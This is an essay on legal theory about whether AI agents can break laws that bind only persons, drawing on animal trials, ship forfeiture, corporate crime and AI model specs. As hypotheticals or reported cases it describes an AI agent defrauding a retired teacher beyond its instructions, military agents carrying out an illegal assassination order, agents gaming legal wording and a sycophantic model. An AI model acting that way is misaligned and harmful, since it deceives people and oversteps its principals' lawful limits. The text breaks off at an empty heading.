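# The Law-Grounding Problem: how an AI system can violate a law when law imposes duties only on persons

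## What does it take to break a law, and why might an AI be unable to?

The Law-Grounding Problem is the question in legal theory of what it means for an AI system to break the law. Laws place duties on persons, which include human beings and organisations such as companies, and AI systems are not persons in that sense. The sentence "that AI broke the law" may therefore have no definite meaning, even if the AI did something that would send a human being to prison. The name comes from Cullen O'Keefe's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (2025), a post for the Institute for Law & AI. The problem matters most for law-following AI, the proposal that developers design AI systems to refuse illegal acts, because a system can do that only if some of the acts open to it would be illegal.

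The systems in question are AI agents, which pursue goals by taking actions themselves, such as using software, sending messages or making purchases, for a person or body called the principal. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) contrasts language models that produce content on request ("copilots") with agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little human oversight ("autopilots"). One of his examples, borrowed from the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman, is an instruction to "make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months" from an investment of $100,000.

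Suppose an agent with this instruction emails a retired teacher. It writes that 200 espresso machines are in a warehouse and that a $4,000 deposit will secure them at half price. The machines do not exist. The teacher pays, and the money goes into the principal's account. The principal never told the agent to lie and does not know that it did.

The agent harmed the teacher, who lost $4,000, but it did not necessarily break the law. A hailstorm that wrecked her greenhouse might cost her just as much without breaking any law.

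### The parts of a violation

In *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 article in the Fordham Law Review, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues define violating the law as acting, or failing to act, "in contravention of duties imposed by law". Under this definition, a rule must place a legal duty on a particular entity, and the law must treat the conduct that breaches the duty as that entity's own. A legal duty is a requirement whose breach makes the entity's conduct unlawful. If a man shoves his neighbour through a shop window, for example, the law treats breaking the glass as the man's act, even though the neighbour's shoulder broke it.

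Many laws also require a mental state, such as intent or knowledge. Under the Model Penal Code, the American Law Institute's template for criminal statutes, a person is not guilty without a voluntary act or an omission (a convulsion or a movement during sleep does not count as voluntary). With some exceptions, the person must also have acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. O'Keefe and colleagues quote both provisions, which refer to "a person".

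The espresso-machine email looks like wire fraud, a federal crime in the United States. The statute, *Fraud by wire, radio, or television* (U.S. Code, 2011 edition), opens with "Whoever" and describes someone who has devised, or intends to devise, a scheme to defraud or to obtain money by false pretences, and who "transmits or causes to be transmitted" a writing by wire, across state or national borders, to carry out the scheme. The basic penalty is a fine, up to 20 years in prison, or both.

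Most of this fits the agent. There is a rule, and a false message was sent to get money. No human chose the words or pressed send, so if the sending was anyone's own act, it was most plausibly the agent's. The phrase "causes to be transmitted" might cover the principal, who started the agent, but the principal had no fraudulent scheme and would probably not be liable for that reason. Whether software can intend anything is disputed, but even if the agent meant to deceive, the statute places no duty on it unless "whoever", the statute's first word, includes the agent. Without that duty, the agent did not violate the statute by sending the email.

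### Duties and claims

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld gave an influential account of duty in a 1913 Yale Law Journal article, which Sichelman (2021), in *Wesley Hohfeld's Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, ranks among the most-cited law articles of all time. Hohfeld complained that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things and drew bad inferences as a result. In the book version, *Fundamental Legal Conceptions* (Hohfeld, 1919), he limited the word to one meaning, for which he thought "claim" the best synonym, and defined that meaning by pairing it with duty. If X has a right that Y stay off X's land, then Y has a duty toward X to stay off it. Hohfeld treats the two statements as equivalent descriptions of one legal relation between X and Y.

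On this account, every duty is owed to someone, who has a matching claim. The agent therefore had a duty not to lie to the teacher if and only if she had a claim against it that it not lie to her. She may well have claims against others, such as the principal or the company that built the agent. But she could have a claim against the agent itself only if a court could recognise it as a party capable of owing her a duty, and it is hard to see what in present law would allow that.

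Hohfeld calls the absence of a duty a "privilege". X has the privilege of walking on his own land, which means only that he has no duty to stay off it. Applied mechanically, this definition would mean that the agent has a privilege of lying to retired teachers. But such a privilege would not require anyone to keep out of the agent's way. In Hohfeld's example, the owners of a shrimp salad tell X that he may eat it if he can, but they do not agree not to interfere. X wrongs nobody by eating the salad, and the owners do not wrong X by holding on to the dish. Similarly, the teacher's bank could block the payment, and her email provider could cut the agent off, without infringing any claim of the agent's. "Privilege" is also probably the wrong word here, because Hohfeld was sorting relations between parties to the legal system. It would be strange to say that the hailstorm has a privilege because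 it has no duty to spare the greenhouse.

The pairing of duties with claims suits private lawsuits better than it suits crime. Wire fraud is an offence whether or not the teacher ever complains, so the pairing holds only if the duty is owed to the public or the state. Some would rather drop the pairing, and *Rights Correlativity*, a paper on Hohfeld's scheme, discusses whether a duty can exist without a matching right. The answer matters little for the email, because even a duty with no matching claim has to fall on some entity, and the doubt is whether the law places any duty on the agent at all.

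Legal duties ordinarily fall on legal persons, which are entities, human or artificial, that the law treats as having both rights and duties. A company, for instance, can own a building and owe tax on it. There are also lesser kinds of legal status than personhood. O'Keefe and colleagues list several entities that the law protects while expecting less of them than of a competent adult, or nothing: children, people in a coma, human corpses, and features of the natural environment. Modern law also gives animals some protection but imposes no duties on them, although courts in earlier centuries put animals on trial. A New York appeals court wrote in 2014 that chimpanzees "cannot bear any legal duties".

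### Who counts as "whoever"

The Dictionary Act, the opening section of the U.S. Code, defines "person" and "whoever" in federal statutes to include corporations, partnerships and several other kinds of company or association, as well as individual human beings. Software is not listed, but a lawyer would have some basis for arguing that "whoever" covers an AI agent, because the word "include" leaves the list open and the definition applies "unless the context indicates otherwise".

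The definition of "person" lists only human beings and bodies through which human beings act together, so a judge who added a computer program would be adding a different kind of thing. The prison term in the wire-fraud statute is weaker evidence for excluding programs than it seems, because corporations cannot go to prison either, and the definition lists them first.

Agency law, the rules on people who act for others, gives a more direct answer. The American Law Institute summarised the American rules in its Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), which judges often follow though it does not bind them. As Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, the Restatement counts as persons individuals, governmental entities, and any organisation or other entity that "has legal capacity to possess rights and incur obligations". According to its commentary, "a computer program is not capable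 of acting as a principal or an agent", and programs, like animals and inanimate objects, are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Since the Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, an "AI agent" is not an agent in the legal sense, and the person it works for is not legally its principal.

The comment concerns who can stand in an agency relationship, a narrower question than who can commit fraud. The drafters also qualified their classification with the words "[a]t present". Powell relies heavily on this qualification, arguing that the drafters had in mind programs that merely execute instructions in a structured setting, and that systems able to cope with events nobody planned for should count as persons.

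The reasoning is also partly circular. The drafters rely on a 2000 article by Joseph Sommer, who denied that a programmed machine could be an agent partly because it owes no duties. If a machine owes no duties because it is not a person, its lack of duties cannot also be the reason it is not a person. Sommer's other reasons avoid this problem. He argued that a machine has no will of its own, that nobody can sue it, and that it has no interests. Modern AI agents cast the most doubt on the claim about will, because Sommer based it on the premise that a machine simply follows its programming.

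Despite advances in the technology, Desai and Riedl (2026) still hold in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that present-day AI agents are "fundamentally software". They use agency law to identify harms and look to engineering to avoid them, for example through the interfaces that connect an agent to other companies' systems. They see incentives and penalties designed for human agents as the wrong tool. On this approach, they would presumably treat the espresso-machine email as a fault to prevent or repair, and see no use in calling it the software's crime.

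The premise that an AI agent is not a person looks sound for American law as it stands, but these texts support it mostly by omission. Congress left software off a list that is not exhaustive. The only express statement is a comment in a non-binding text on a neighbouring subject, and it covers only the law at the time it was written.

### The problem as O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan put it

This gap causes trouble for law-following AI. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents that are loyal to their principals within the limits of the law, so that an agent refuses both illegal orders and illegal means to a lawful end. They also use "law-following AI" to mean the policy of requiring such design, and they think the case for it is strongest where agents exercise government power. The alternative they fear is the "AI henchman", an agent that breaks the law whenever doing so serves its principal. Earlier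 scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few fixed rules into code, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues expect the agent to read statutes and cases in ordinary language and reason about them. They do not insist on perfect obedience to every law, and they are unsure which laws should count beyond a core of criminal, constitutional and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs). A law-following agent would not have emailed the teacher, because sending the email would have been illegal. But if law imposes duties only on persons, it is unclear how an AI agent's sending the email could have been illegal.

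O'Keefe and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, raised this difficulty against their own proposal in the Lawfare article *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025). They wrote that the law imposes duties on persons, that AI agents are not persons, and that they were not arguing that AI agents should be. Saying that AIs should follow the law is then a bit like saying that cows or rocks should. They call it "an empty statement" because there are currently no applicable laws for AIs to follow.

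The comparison between an AI agent and a cow concerns legal status, not ability. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think duties make sense for AI agents and not for cows because an AI agent can read the wire-fraud statute and a cow cannot. But reading a statute does not make the reader subject to it. An agent might correctly predict that a jury would convict any human who sent the espresso-machine email, but that would not settle whether it was illegal for the agent to send it.

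When O'Keefe named the problem that August, he wrote that law-following AI requires "defining AI actions as either legal or illegal", and that courts generally cannot reason about the legality of an actor's conduct unless the actor has some legally recognised status. AI systems currently have none. In the May version, the missing status was personhood. The later wording is better because it makes clear that a status short of personhood could be enough, which is the solution both texts go on to propose. O'Keefe calls this solution the Actual Approach and contrasts it with a Fictive Approach, on which an AI "breaks" a law when a human who did the same would have broken it.

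O'Keefe and colleagues note that by February 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, required them to "[c]omply with applicable laws" and not to engage in illegal activity, including by "directly taking illegal actions". If O'Keefe is right about the law, a model could never break this rule, taken literally, by an act of its own.

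## Has the law ever treated something other than a person as the wrongdoer?

The Law-Grounding Problem depends on the premise that only persons can break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues put it more strongly, writing that the modern legal system "always aims its commands at human beings". They argue that the law regulates a company by regulating the people through whom it acts. But courts have hanged pigs for murder and confiscated ships for piracy. If the pigs and ships broke the law, perhaps an AI agent can too. Whether they did depends on who had the legal duty, and that is not always the one the court judged or the one who bore the loss.

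### Pigs and chimpanzees

In 1457, a court in Savigny, France, tried a sow and her six piglets for killing a five-year-old boy, Jehan Martin. *Animal Trials* (Dinzelbacher, 2002) quotes a court document that accuses them of "murder and homicide". The court had the sow hanged from a tree by her hind legs. According to *Medieval animal trials* (2013), the court returned the piglets to their owner because of their youth and "the corrupting influence of their mother".

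Officials treated cases against animals as ordinary criminal business. MacGregor (2019), in *Criminalising Animals in Medieval France*, studied the receipts for animal executions and found that clerks wrote "murder" more often than "homicide", although a French law book of the time reserved "murder" for planned killings. In 1349, a prison in Normandy charged two deniers a day to keep a pig that had eaten a child, the same rate it charged for a man suspected of stealing cloth. The pig stayed for 146 days. In 1386, an executioner travelled almost 80 kilometres to hang another pig.

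The courts judged the animal, but it is hard to find any law that placed a duty on it. Dinzelbacher knows of no town code, regional law book or royal law that mentions summoning an animal before a judge. The courts apparently applied the law of homicide, which was meant for people, to pigs. Some contemporaries thought this made no sense. The French jurist Philippe de Beaumanoir wrote in 1283 that crimes require intention, which beasts cannot have because they do not know good from bad. He blamed the custom on greedy lords, who took a share of the penalties. In 1666, a Protestant church council in Bern objected that an ox "did not receive any law", so it could not sin by breaking one or be punished for it. This objection is essentially the Law-Grounding Problem, applied to an ox instead of an AI agent.

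Historians disagree about what the officials believed. According to the University of Groningen's *Bij de beesten af* (2022), they knew that a pig understood nothing of its trial, and they punished it as a ritual to restore an order in which humans ranked above animals. Dinzelbacher thinks the documents leave no doubt that courts expected animals to understand them. In 1595, for example, the authorities in Leiden ordered the public execution of a dog that had bitten a child, "to deter all other dogs". Dinzelbacher finds this baffling, since few dogs could have been there to watch. The ritual explanation seems easier to believe, at least for pigs. According to court minutes, the executions also had a more sensible purpose, which was to warn owners to supervise their animals.

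The owner lost a valuable animal, while the local jurisdiction generally paid for the execution. If the court could not seize the animal, it might penalize the owner. When a horse killed a man at Bondy, near Paris, in 1317, the owner hid the horse. He had to pay a fine and the horse's value, and the judges still had an effigy of the horse dragged and hanged.

When an animal damaged goods, the courts did not try the animal, and the victim sued the owner for compensation. Roman law had also made owners pay for some harm done by their domesticated animals, whether or not the owners were at fault. A passage in the Digest, the Roman compilation of legal writings, describes such harm as damage without a wrong, because an animal lacks reason and so cannot commit one. *Prosecuting animals in Medieval Europe* (2009) raises the possibility that the animal trials were linked to these Roman claims. If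 they were, the trials reversed the Roman reasoning by treating the animal as a wrongdoer.

A New York appeals court reasoned similarly in People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project v. Lavery (2014). It refused an animal-rights group's request for a writ of habeas corpus, an order used to free someone from unlawful detention, on behalf of a chimpanzee named Tommy. The court said that legal personhood involves duties as well as rights, and held that chimpanzees cannot bear duties or "be held legally accountable for their actions". Babies cannot either, but the court answered that human beings collectively can bear legal responsibility. This answer seems to rely more on Tommy's species than on his abilities.

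The reasoning in Lavery looks circular when combined with the premise of the Law-Grounding Problem, in the same way as Joseph Sommer's argument about programmed machines. It is not circular if the court meant only the capacity to bear duties, because an entity could have that capacity before the law imposes any duties on it. An AI agent that can read a statute and act on it has at least part of the capacity that Tommy lacked. Whether the agent could be held accountable is more doubtful, because it is unclear what a fine or a prison sentence would do to it. The court also did not say that everything capable of bearing duties is a person.

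### Ships

Ships are a better candidate than pigs for a non-human wrongdoer, because Congress wrote the rule into law and the Supreme Court defended it. In an 1819 Act, Congress allowed American warships to capture any armed vessel that had attempted a "piratical aggression", and courts to confiscate and sell it.

In 1822, an American warship captured the Palmyra, an armed brig that claimed to be a Spanish privateer (a private ship licensed to attack enemy shipping). The brig's claimants argued that no court could confiscate it without first convicting somebody of piracy. Justice Joseph Story rejected this argument in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *The Palmyra* (1827). The Crown needed a conviction before it could take a felon's goods, he explained, because losing them was part of the felon's punishment. But a proceeding in rem is brought directly against a thing. Story wrote that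 in such a case "the offence is attached primarily to the thing", so a court can confiscate it even if nobody has been convicted. He added that Congress had not provided any personal punishment for the "aggressions" listed in the piracy statute, so if confiscation required a conviction, courts could never confiscate a ship for committing them. The Court still returned the Palmyra to its claimants, because the judges were divided on whether the facts justified taking it.

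The owners of the next brig, the Malek Adhel, lost their ship even though the government admitted that they had never authorised or even contemplated what its captain did. The brig left New York in June 1840 on an ordinary trading voyage. Over the next weeks its captain, Joseph Nunez, chased other ships and fired at several of them for no clear reason. His men took twenty dollars from one Portuguese brig to pay for the shot he had fired at it. *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel* (1844), also known as Harmony v. United States, upheld the confiscation. Story, writing again for the U.S. Supreme Court, said that the law treats the vessel as "the offender, as the guilty instrument or thing", whatever its owner did or knew.

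Although this literally means that a ship committed an offence, Story did not think the ship had done anything without its crew. He quoted an earlier opinion by Chief Justice John Marshall, who conceded that "inanimate matter can commit no offence" but pointed out that the crew put the ship in action and the master guided the crew. The offence started with human conduct, and the law attributed it to the ship. Story justified this on practical grounds, calling it "the only adequate means" of suppressing such wrongs or compensating the victims. Even if the captain vanishes or the owner lives abroad, a warship can still tow the ship into port.

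The 1819 Act also did not place a duty on ships. Its section on vessels sets out only what courts may do with a ship after an aggression. The duties are in a separate section, which makes death the penalty for "any person" who commits piracy as the law of nations defines it. So the duties fell on Nunez and his crew, the court judged the brig, and the owners lost a vessel for which, according to Nunez, somebody had offered $22,000. The owners kept the cargo, because the Act did not mention cargo and they had done nothing wrong.

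O'Keefe and colleagues say that proceedings in rem really concern the legal relations between humans and the thing. This mostly fits the Malek Adhel, whose owners claimed the ship in court and lost. But if the case was only about humans, it is odd that blameless owners lost a whole ship. Justice Story's answer was that anyone who sends out a ship "impliedly submits" to the risk of forfeiture.

A similar rule for AI agents could be useful. A court might seize or shut down the agent that emailed the retired teacher about espresso machines, without proof that its principal did anything wrong. But the rule would only make the agent a thing the court may take, and would not give it a duty to breach. Marshall's explanation would also fit the agent badly, because Nunez ordered his men to fire, whereas no human chose the words of the email.

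### Corporations

English common law traditionally held that a corporation could not commit a crime. American courts had already moved away from this view when the Supreme Court decided New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States in 1909. The railroad had secretly refunded part of the published freight rate to a sugar shipper, which the Elkins Act of 1903 made a crime. Under that Act, whatever an employee did within the scope of the job counted as the company's own act. The railroad objected that a fine would punish its innocent stockholders. The Court upheld the conviction, reasoning that corporations carried on most of the country's business and that exempting them from criminal law would remove the only effective means of controlling them. Story had defended the confiscation of ships on much the same grounds.

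Unlike the Malek Adhel, the railroad had a duty of its own, because the Act forbade the company itself to give rebates. The court convicted both the company and its assistant traffic manager, and the company's fine came out of its stockholders' property, as the railroad had complained. This makes the corporation the best precedent for law-following AI in one respect, because it can break the law without being a human being. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the invention of corporate personhood as an earlier change of the kind they want.

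But a corporation is a legal person, so the 1909 case counts against the claim that only humans can break the law but is consistent with the claim that only persons can. The case also depended on the act of a human manager, who granted the rebate. The law attributed his conduct to the railroad, just as courts usually infer a corporation's intent from what its employees intended. A court could have attributed the espresso-machine email to the employer in the same way if an employee had sent it, but no employee did.

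### Enslaved people

O'Keefe and colleagues propose making AI agents "legal actors", which would have duties whether or not they had rights. They acknowledge one troubling historical example, slavery, and describe enslaved people as having had duties but no rights under the law. "Almost no rights" would be more accurate, since some slave states, for instance, made it a crime to murder an enslaved person.

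Enslaved people themselves stood trial and suffered the punishment. Their owners sometimes did not even bear the financial loss. Virginia, for example, compensated owners for the enslaved people it executed.

Even when American law treated enslaved people as property, it probably still regarded them as persons when it placed duties on them. In United States v. Amy, an 1859 case in a federal court in Virginia, an enslaved woman was accused of stealing a letter from the mail. The statute applied to "any person", and her lawyer argued that a slave was not legally a person. Chief Justice Roger Taney, who had written the Dred Scott decision two years earlier, rejected the argument. He held that Amy was both property and a person, and that as a person she had to obey the law. So the court could convict her only by counting her as a person, even though the law denied her almost all the rights and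 protections that persons normally receive.

O'Keefe and colleagues reject slavery as a model. They quote the legal scholar Roger Michalski, who wrote that slave codes "should not serve as a model for, really, anything". They suggest that nothing has had legal duties without rights since abolition because the law has recognised that every natural being able to respond to legal reasoning, meaning every human, should also have rights.

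This explanation is somewhat awkward for O'Keefe and colleagues' own proposal. They think AI agents are suited to duties because these agents can respond to legal reasoning. If that ability was also why enslaved people should have had rights, AI agents would have a similar claim to rights. A better explanation is that enslaved people had lives and interests of their own that the law should have protected but did not. It is an open question whether AI agents have any interests. If they have none, giving them duties without rights would not wrong them. O'Keefe and colleagues do not rule out that some AI systems have interests that deserve protection. They also wonder whether a society could indefinitely withhold rights from AI agents that had become important to its economy, whatever the moral case.

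### Funds and estates

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, looks for a less disturbing precedent in present-day law. She argues that several legal systems already recognise bodies that have duties without being legal persons, and she uses five criteria to pick the ones that a law for AI agents could build on. The body should have its own tax number, hold assets separate from everyone else's, and be able to sue and be sued in its own name. The individuals connected with it should not automatically be liable for what it owes, and a supervisory authority should have to approve it before it starts to operate.

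She thinks Spain's *entidades sin personalidad jurídica* (entities without legal personality) and the United Kingdom's authorised unit trusts do best on this test. The Spanish entities include investment funds, communities of flat owners in a building, and estates that heirs have not yet accepted. The British ones are investment funds set up as trusts and approved by the Financial Conduct Authority. If AI agents became a new type of Spanish entity, each could have a tax number, a representative such as its developer, and money set aside to pay fines and damages. A regulator could take away an agent's licence to use computing power if it kept trying to break the law.

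None of the five criteria tests whether the body itself owes a duty or does anything that could breach one. Most of them help a claimant or regulator find the body and collect from it. Hernandez Delgado asserts that duties attach to a unit trust and "not solely to its human fiduciaries", but her description of how the law works suggests otherwise. On her account, claimants sue the trust, and regulators sanction it, "via its authorised manager or trustee". The regulator can freeze or wind up the fund if the fiduciaries fail to prevent misconduct, so the failure is theirs. English law does not generally treat a trust as an entity. The trustee holds the property, owes the duties and appears in court, and in a unit trust both the trustee and the manager are companies.

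Spain's General Tax Law is a stronger example. It expressly allows certain bodies without legal personality to owe tax, including estates that no heir has accepted. There may not yet be an heir who could owe the money, so the law places the duty on the estate. This is an exception to the rule that legal duties fall only on legal persons, and it suggests that the rule is more of a convention than a conceptual truth.

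Still, an estate cannot fill in a tax return. Its administrator files the return and pays the tax out of the estate's money. Estates also fail one of Hernandez Delgado's own criteria, since no authority approves them in advance. Spanish investment funds do need approval, but a management company runs them.

These bodies show that the law can make a pool of assets owe money while people or companies do all the acting. In the espresso-machine case, by contrast, the agent acts and may own nothing. Under Hernandez Delgado's version of the unit trust, a licensed developer would operate the AI agent as its fiduciary. A court could enforce the developer's duties, but those duties alone would not make the agent's email a breach of any duty the agent itself owed.

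### Defendants with nobody behind them

The pigs had owners, the Malek Adhel had a crew, and the railroad had managers. But medieval and early modern church courts also tried animals that no one owned or controlled, such as locusts, mice and beetle larvae that were eating crops.

At Lausanne, according to Dinzelbacher, the community asked the bishop for help, and a court messenger ordered the vermin to appear on a given date. At the hearing, the judge took one of them in his hand and commanded it to leave the area within a certain time. If the animals stayed, he cursed and excommunicated them, although they had never belonged to the Church. Animals sometimes had lawyers. The French jurist Bartholomé Chassenée supposedly argued that the rats of Autun had missed their court date because too many cats were threatening them, though Dinzelbacher warns that the story may confuse Chassenée's own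 cases with others he only discussed. In 1520, a judge at Glurns in Tyrol banished the local field mice but gave the youngest and the pregnant ones a temporary reprieve.

Nobody owned these animals, so no owner could lose property or pay a fine in their place. The court addressed its order to the vermin and condemned them for disobeying it. In form, this comes closer than anything else in this history to a duty that fell only on a non-person. The vermin usually stayed despite the order. The clergy then held processions and urged the faithful to pay more tithes, and if the damage went on, they explained that God was punishing the people for their sins.

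So courts have occasionally named a wrongdoer when no human had to answer for it, but then they had no way to make the judgment effective. A duty placed on an AI agent would not necessarily be as useless, because an AI agent can read a court order and might comply with it. Among the other defendants, only the humans could do that. The larvae could not understand the bishop's order, and a brig or an unclaimed estate cannot understand anything.

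## What does law-following AI lose if no AI act can be illegal?

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan call "AIs should follow the law" an empty statement because no laws currently apply to AI systems. A reconstruction of the argument, with each step written out, has three premises:

1. A law-following AI has to sort the acts open to it into legal and illegal ones.
2. An act is illegal only if the one who does it has a legal duty not to.
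3. AI systems have no legal duties.

If no act by an AI system can be illegal, instructing it to follow the law rules nothing out. The agent that sold nonexistent espresso machines to a retired teacher would have complied with that instruction.

Anyone who wants the instruction to mean something has to reject one of the premises. O'Keefe's Actual Approach would make the third premise false by changing the law so that AI systems have duties. Others would give them duties by making them legal persons. Under the Fictive Approach, the second premise is false. The espresso-machine email counts as illegal because a human who sent it would have committed fraud, so the agent needs no duty of its own.

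One can also reject the first premise and stop asking whether the agent's acts are illegal. The law could make the principal repay the teacher, perhaps by extending respondeat superior, the rule that an employer is liable for wrongs its employee commits in the course of the work. Or it could require developers to build agents that cannot ask strangers for money without human approval.

The first premise is too strong, because part of a law-following agent's job is to refuse illegal orders. Orders usually come from humans, who have legal duties, so an agent can often recognise an illegal order without considering its own legal status. If the principal had told the agent to defraud the teacher, the principal would have broken the law by using the agent to do it. The argument applies fully only when a principal gives a lawful instruction and the agent chooses fraud on its own, as it did here.

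### What developers tell their models

AI companies were telling their models to obey the law before O'Keefe named the problem. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* presented the first version of the company's rules for its models, which included "Comply with applicable laws". Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes the rule as saying that the assistant should not "promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity", and objects that this is not what the law requires, at least in the United States. Most of the rule has a clear meaning even if no AI act can be illegal, because a model can facilitate a crime that a human user commits.

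The February 2025 wording of the rule covered only law-breaking by the assistant itself, which in O'Keefe's view cannot currently happen. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rule among the platform rules, which outrank instructions from developers and users.

The same rule also forbids "producing content that's illegal", which is easier to interpret. Some images are illegal for people to possess or distribute however they were made, so a tester can recognise one without deciding whether the model broke a law. Actions taken by software have no comparable legal classification.

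OpenAI clearly intends the model itself to comply with the law. The October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec* describes everything after the overview as "direct instructions to the model". *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on designing AI systems to operate in accordance with law, still describes the Model Spec as requiring compliance with applicable laws.

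Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its model Claude was a set of principles for choosing between possible responses during training. It avoided the difficulty, probably by accident. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a principle that favours the response "least associated with planning or engaging in any illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". Because the principle does not specify whose activity it means, a response can be associated with a crime that somebody else would commit. Claude could therefore violate the principle even if it could not violate the law.

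That constitution also borrowed from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. According to Kolt and colleagues, the revised constitution of 2026 no longer incorporates such legal and quasi-legal texts, but tries to give more guidance on what Claude should do when its values conflict.

The Law-Grounding Problem probably has little effect on instructions like these at present. A language model learns what "illegal" means from ordinary usage, which would count the espresso-machine email as illegal. The people who grade its answers during training presumably use the word the same way. A more pressing problem for developers is that models do not reliably follow even clear rules. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, cite an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although the company's specification prohibits sycophancy.

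The problem could get worse as models get better at legal reasoning. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's later model o3 earned several A+ grades. An agent that read "applicable laws" as carefully as a good lawyer might conclude that no laws apply to it, and it would have a strong case. Kolt and colleagues worry more generally about AI systems that learn to satisfy the wording of legal rules while defeating their purpose, and this agent could do so without obeying any law.

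### How a test decides what counts as a violation

To test whether an agent is law-following, someone could put it in a simulated marketplace, tell it to make money, and count how often it breaks the law. If no AI act can be illegal, a literal count would always be zero, and an agent that defrauded every customer would get a perfect score.

Kolt and colleagues describe how such tests could work. A tester might check whether an agent makes fraudulent claims when it writes advertisements, or whether it complies with labour law when it hires people. In their most detailed example, a coding agent has to build a website that hosts content. The test would record whether the agent fills the site with copyrighted material and whether it tries to get permission first.

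Before anyone can score these tests, someone has to choose which country's law counts. It could be the country where the agent operates, where its servers are or where its user lives. They also have to choose the areas of law, a method of interpreting them, and how much assurance of compliance is enough. Kolt and colleagues note that existing tests mostly measure whether a model can do legal work, such as finding statutes, rather than whether it complies with the law. Several tests that do measure compliance cover only narrow fields, such as the EU's data protection rules.

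Kolt and colleagues suggest deciding what counts as a violation by applying the rules that would apply "as if such systems were human actors". Their legally aligned agent avoids fraud "irrespective of whether the relevant laws in fact apply" to it. This is the Fictive Approach, though they don't call it that. They also mention changing the law so that it does apply to AI systems, which O'Keefe, a co-author, prefers in his own work.

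The second draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which O'Keefe and colleagues cite, takes a similar approach. It lists "lawlessness" among the tendencies that developers of the riskiest models should consider, and defines it partly as acting without reasonable regard to legal duties "that would be imposed on similarly situated persons".

Some comparison of this kind is hard to avoid. Even an agent that judged whether an act is legal by predicting what a court would do, a possibility raised in the proceedings of the 2025 workshop, would need one. A court deciding whether the agent itself committed wire fraud would probably throw the case out, because the statute does not apply to software. An agent that predicted this correctly would therefore approve the espresso-machine email. It has to predict the verdict on someone else, such as a human who had sent the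 same message.

A pass mark also has to allow for some disobedience. O'Keefe and colleagues report from the workshop that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. Kolt and colleagues cite breaking the speed limit in a medical emergency. This difficulty would remain even if AI systems had legal duties, since a legislature would still have to decide how many breaches to allow.

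### Why government agents matter most

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan have strong opinions on how the law should regulate AI agents that exercise the government's most coercive powers, such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment. They imagine AI investigators that apply for a search warrant, hack into a suspect's devices and pass the evidence to AI prosecutors. They do not have strong opinions on agents that work for private principals. If a private agent causes harm, the police and the civil courts can often respond.

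Lawsuits work less well against a government. Officials and the state have immunities that can block a claim even if they acted illegally. The workshop proceedings add that the government may pay an official's damages, that a pardon may follow a criminal conviction, and that the government usually has far more resources than the person suing it. Legal systems therefore rely heavily on preventing illegal government acts, for example by issuing injunctions and requiring several officials to agree.

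One of these safeguards is that an official who wants something illegal done usually needs other people to do it, and they may refuse, if only because they fear prison. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan point out that AI agents have no such fear, and that an agent trained only to be loyal might carry out an order that no human would.

O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate this with a president who is losing her 2032 re-election campaign and secretly orders military AI agents to assassinate her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off the Mackinac Bridge in Michigan, killing everyone on board. The story adapts a hypothetical from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in Trump v. United States, the 2024 case in which the Supreme Court held that presidents are immune from prosecution for acts within their exclusive constitutional powers. Lawyers disagree about whether that immunity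 would cover an assassination, but O'Keefe and colleagues say the order would be unlawful even if it did, and that a soldier who received it would have a duty to disobey.

The story gives a strong reason to build agents that refuse such orders, but it is a poor example of the Law-Grounding Problem. The president's order is illegal because of her duties, so an agent that refused all unlawful orders would have refused this one even if the agent had no duties of its own.

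In a better example, an official lawfully asks an AI agent to find out who leaked a memo, and the agent breaks into a reporter's phone without a warrant. The federal computer-crime statute begins with "whoever", like the wire-fraud statute, so it probably does not apply to the agent. But the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, limits what the government may do. If a court treated the break-in as the government's own search, the search could be unconstitutional whether or not the agent had any duties. The Law-Grounding Problem may therefore weaken constitutional limits less than it weakens criminal statutes, which would help O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, since their main concern is government AI agents. This still depends on whether courts attribute to the government something that no official chose.

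The scholars at the workshop disagreed about whether liability would be enough to control private agents. Some thought that rules adapted from employers' liability would give companies adequate incentives. Others pointed out that insurers will bear much of the cost, and that insurance does not seem to have improved practices much in the similar field of cybersecurity. Few disputed that liability will deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials. The workshop was about law-following AI, so the attendees were perhaps more sympathetic to this claim than most scholars, but it is plausible anyway.

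O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress fund government AI agents only if they are law-following, and require the government to prove this with a specified test before using them. The definition of "law-following" matters more in a statute than in a developer's instructions, because some of the statute's readers will want it to mean as little as possible. If Congress required only that agents "do not violate the law", an agency could argue that its AI henchmen qualified, since nothing they did would violate any law. The argument would probably fail, because judges try not to read statutes in ways that make them pointless. But a judge would then have to decide what the phrase meant, and it would be easier for Congress to define it in the statute.

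### Would a list of forbidden acts be enough?

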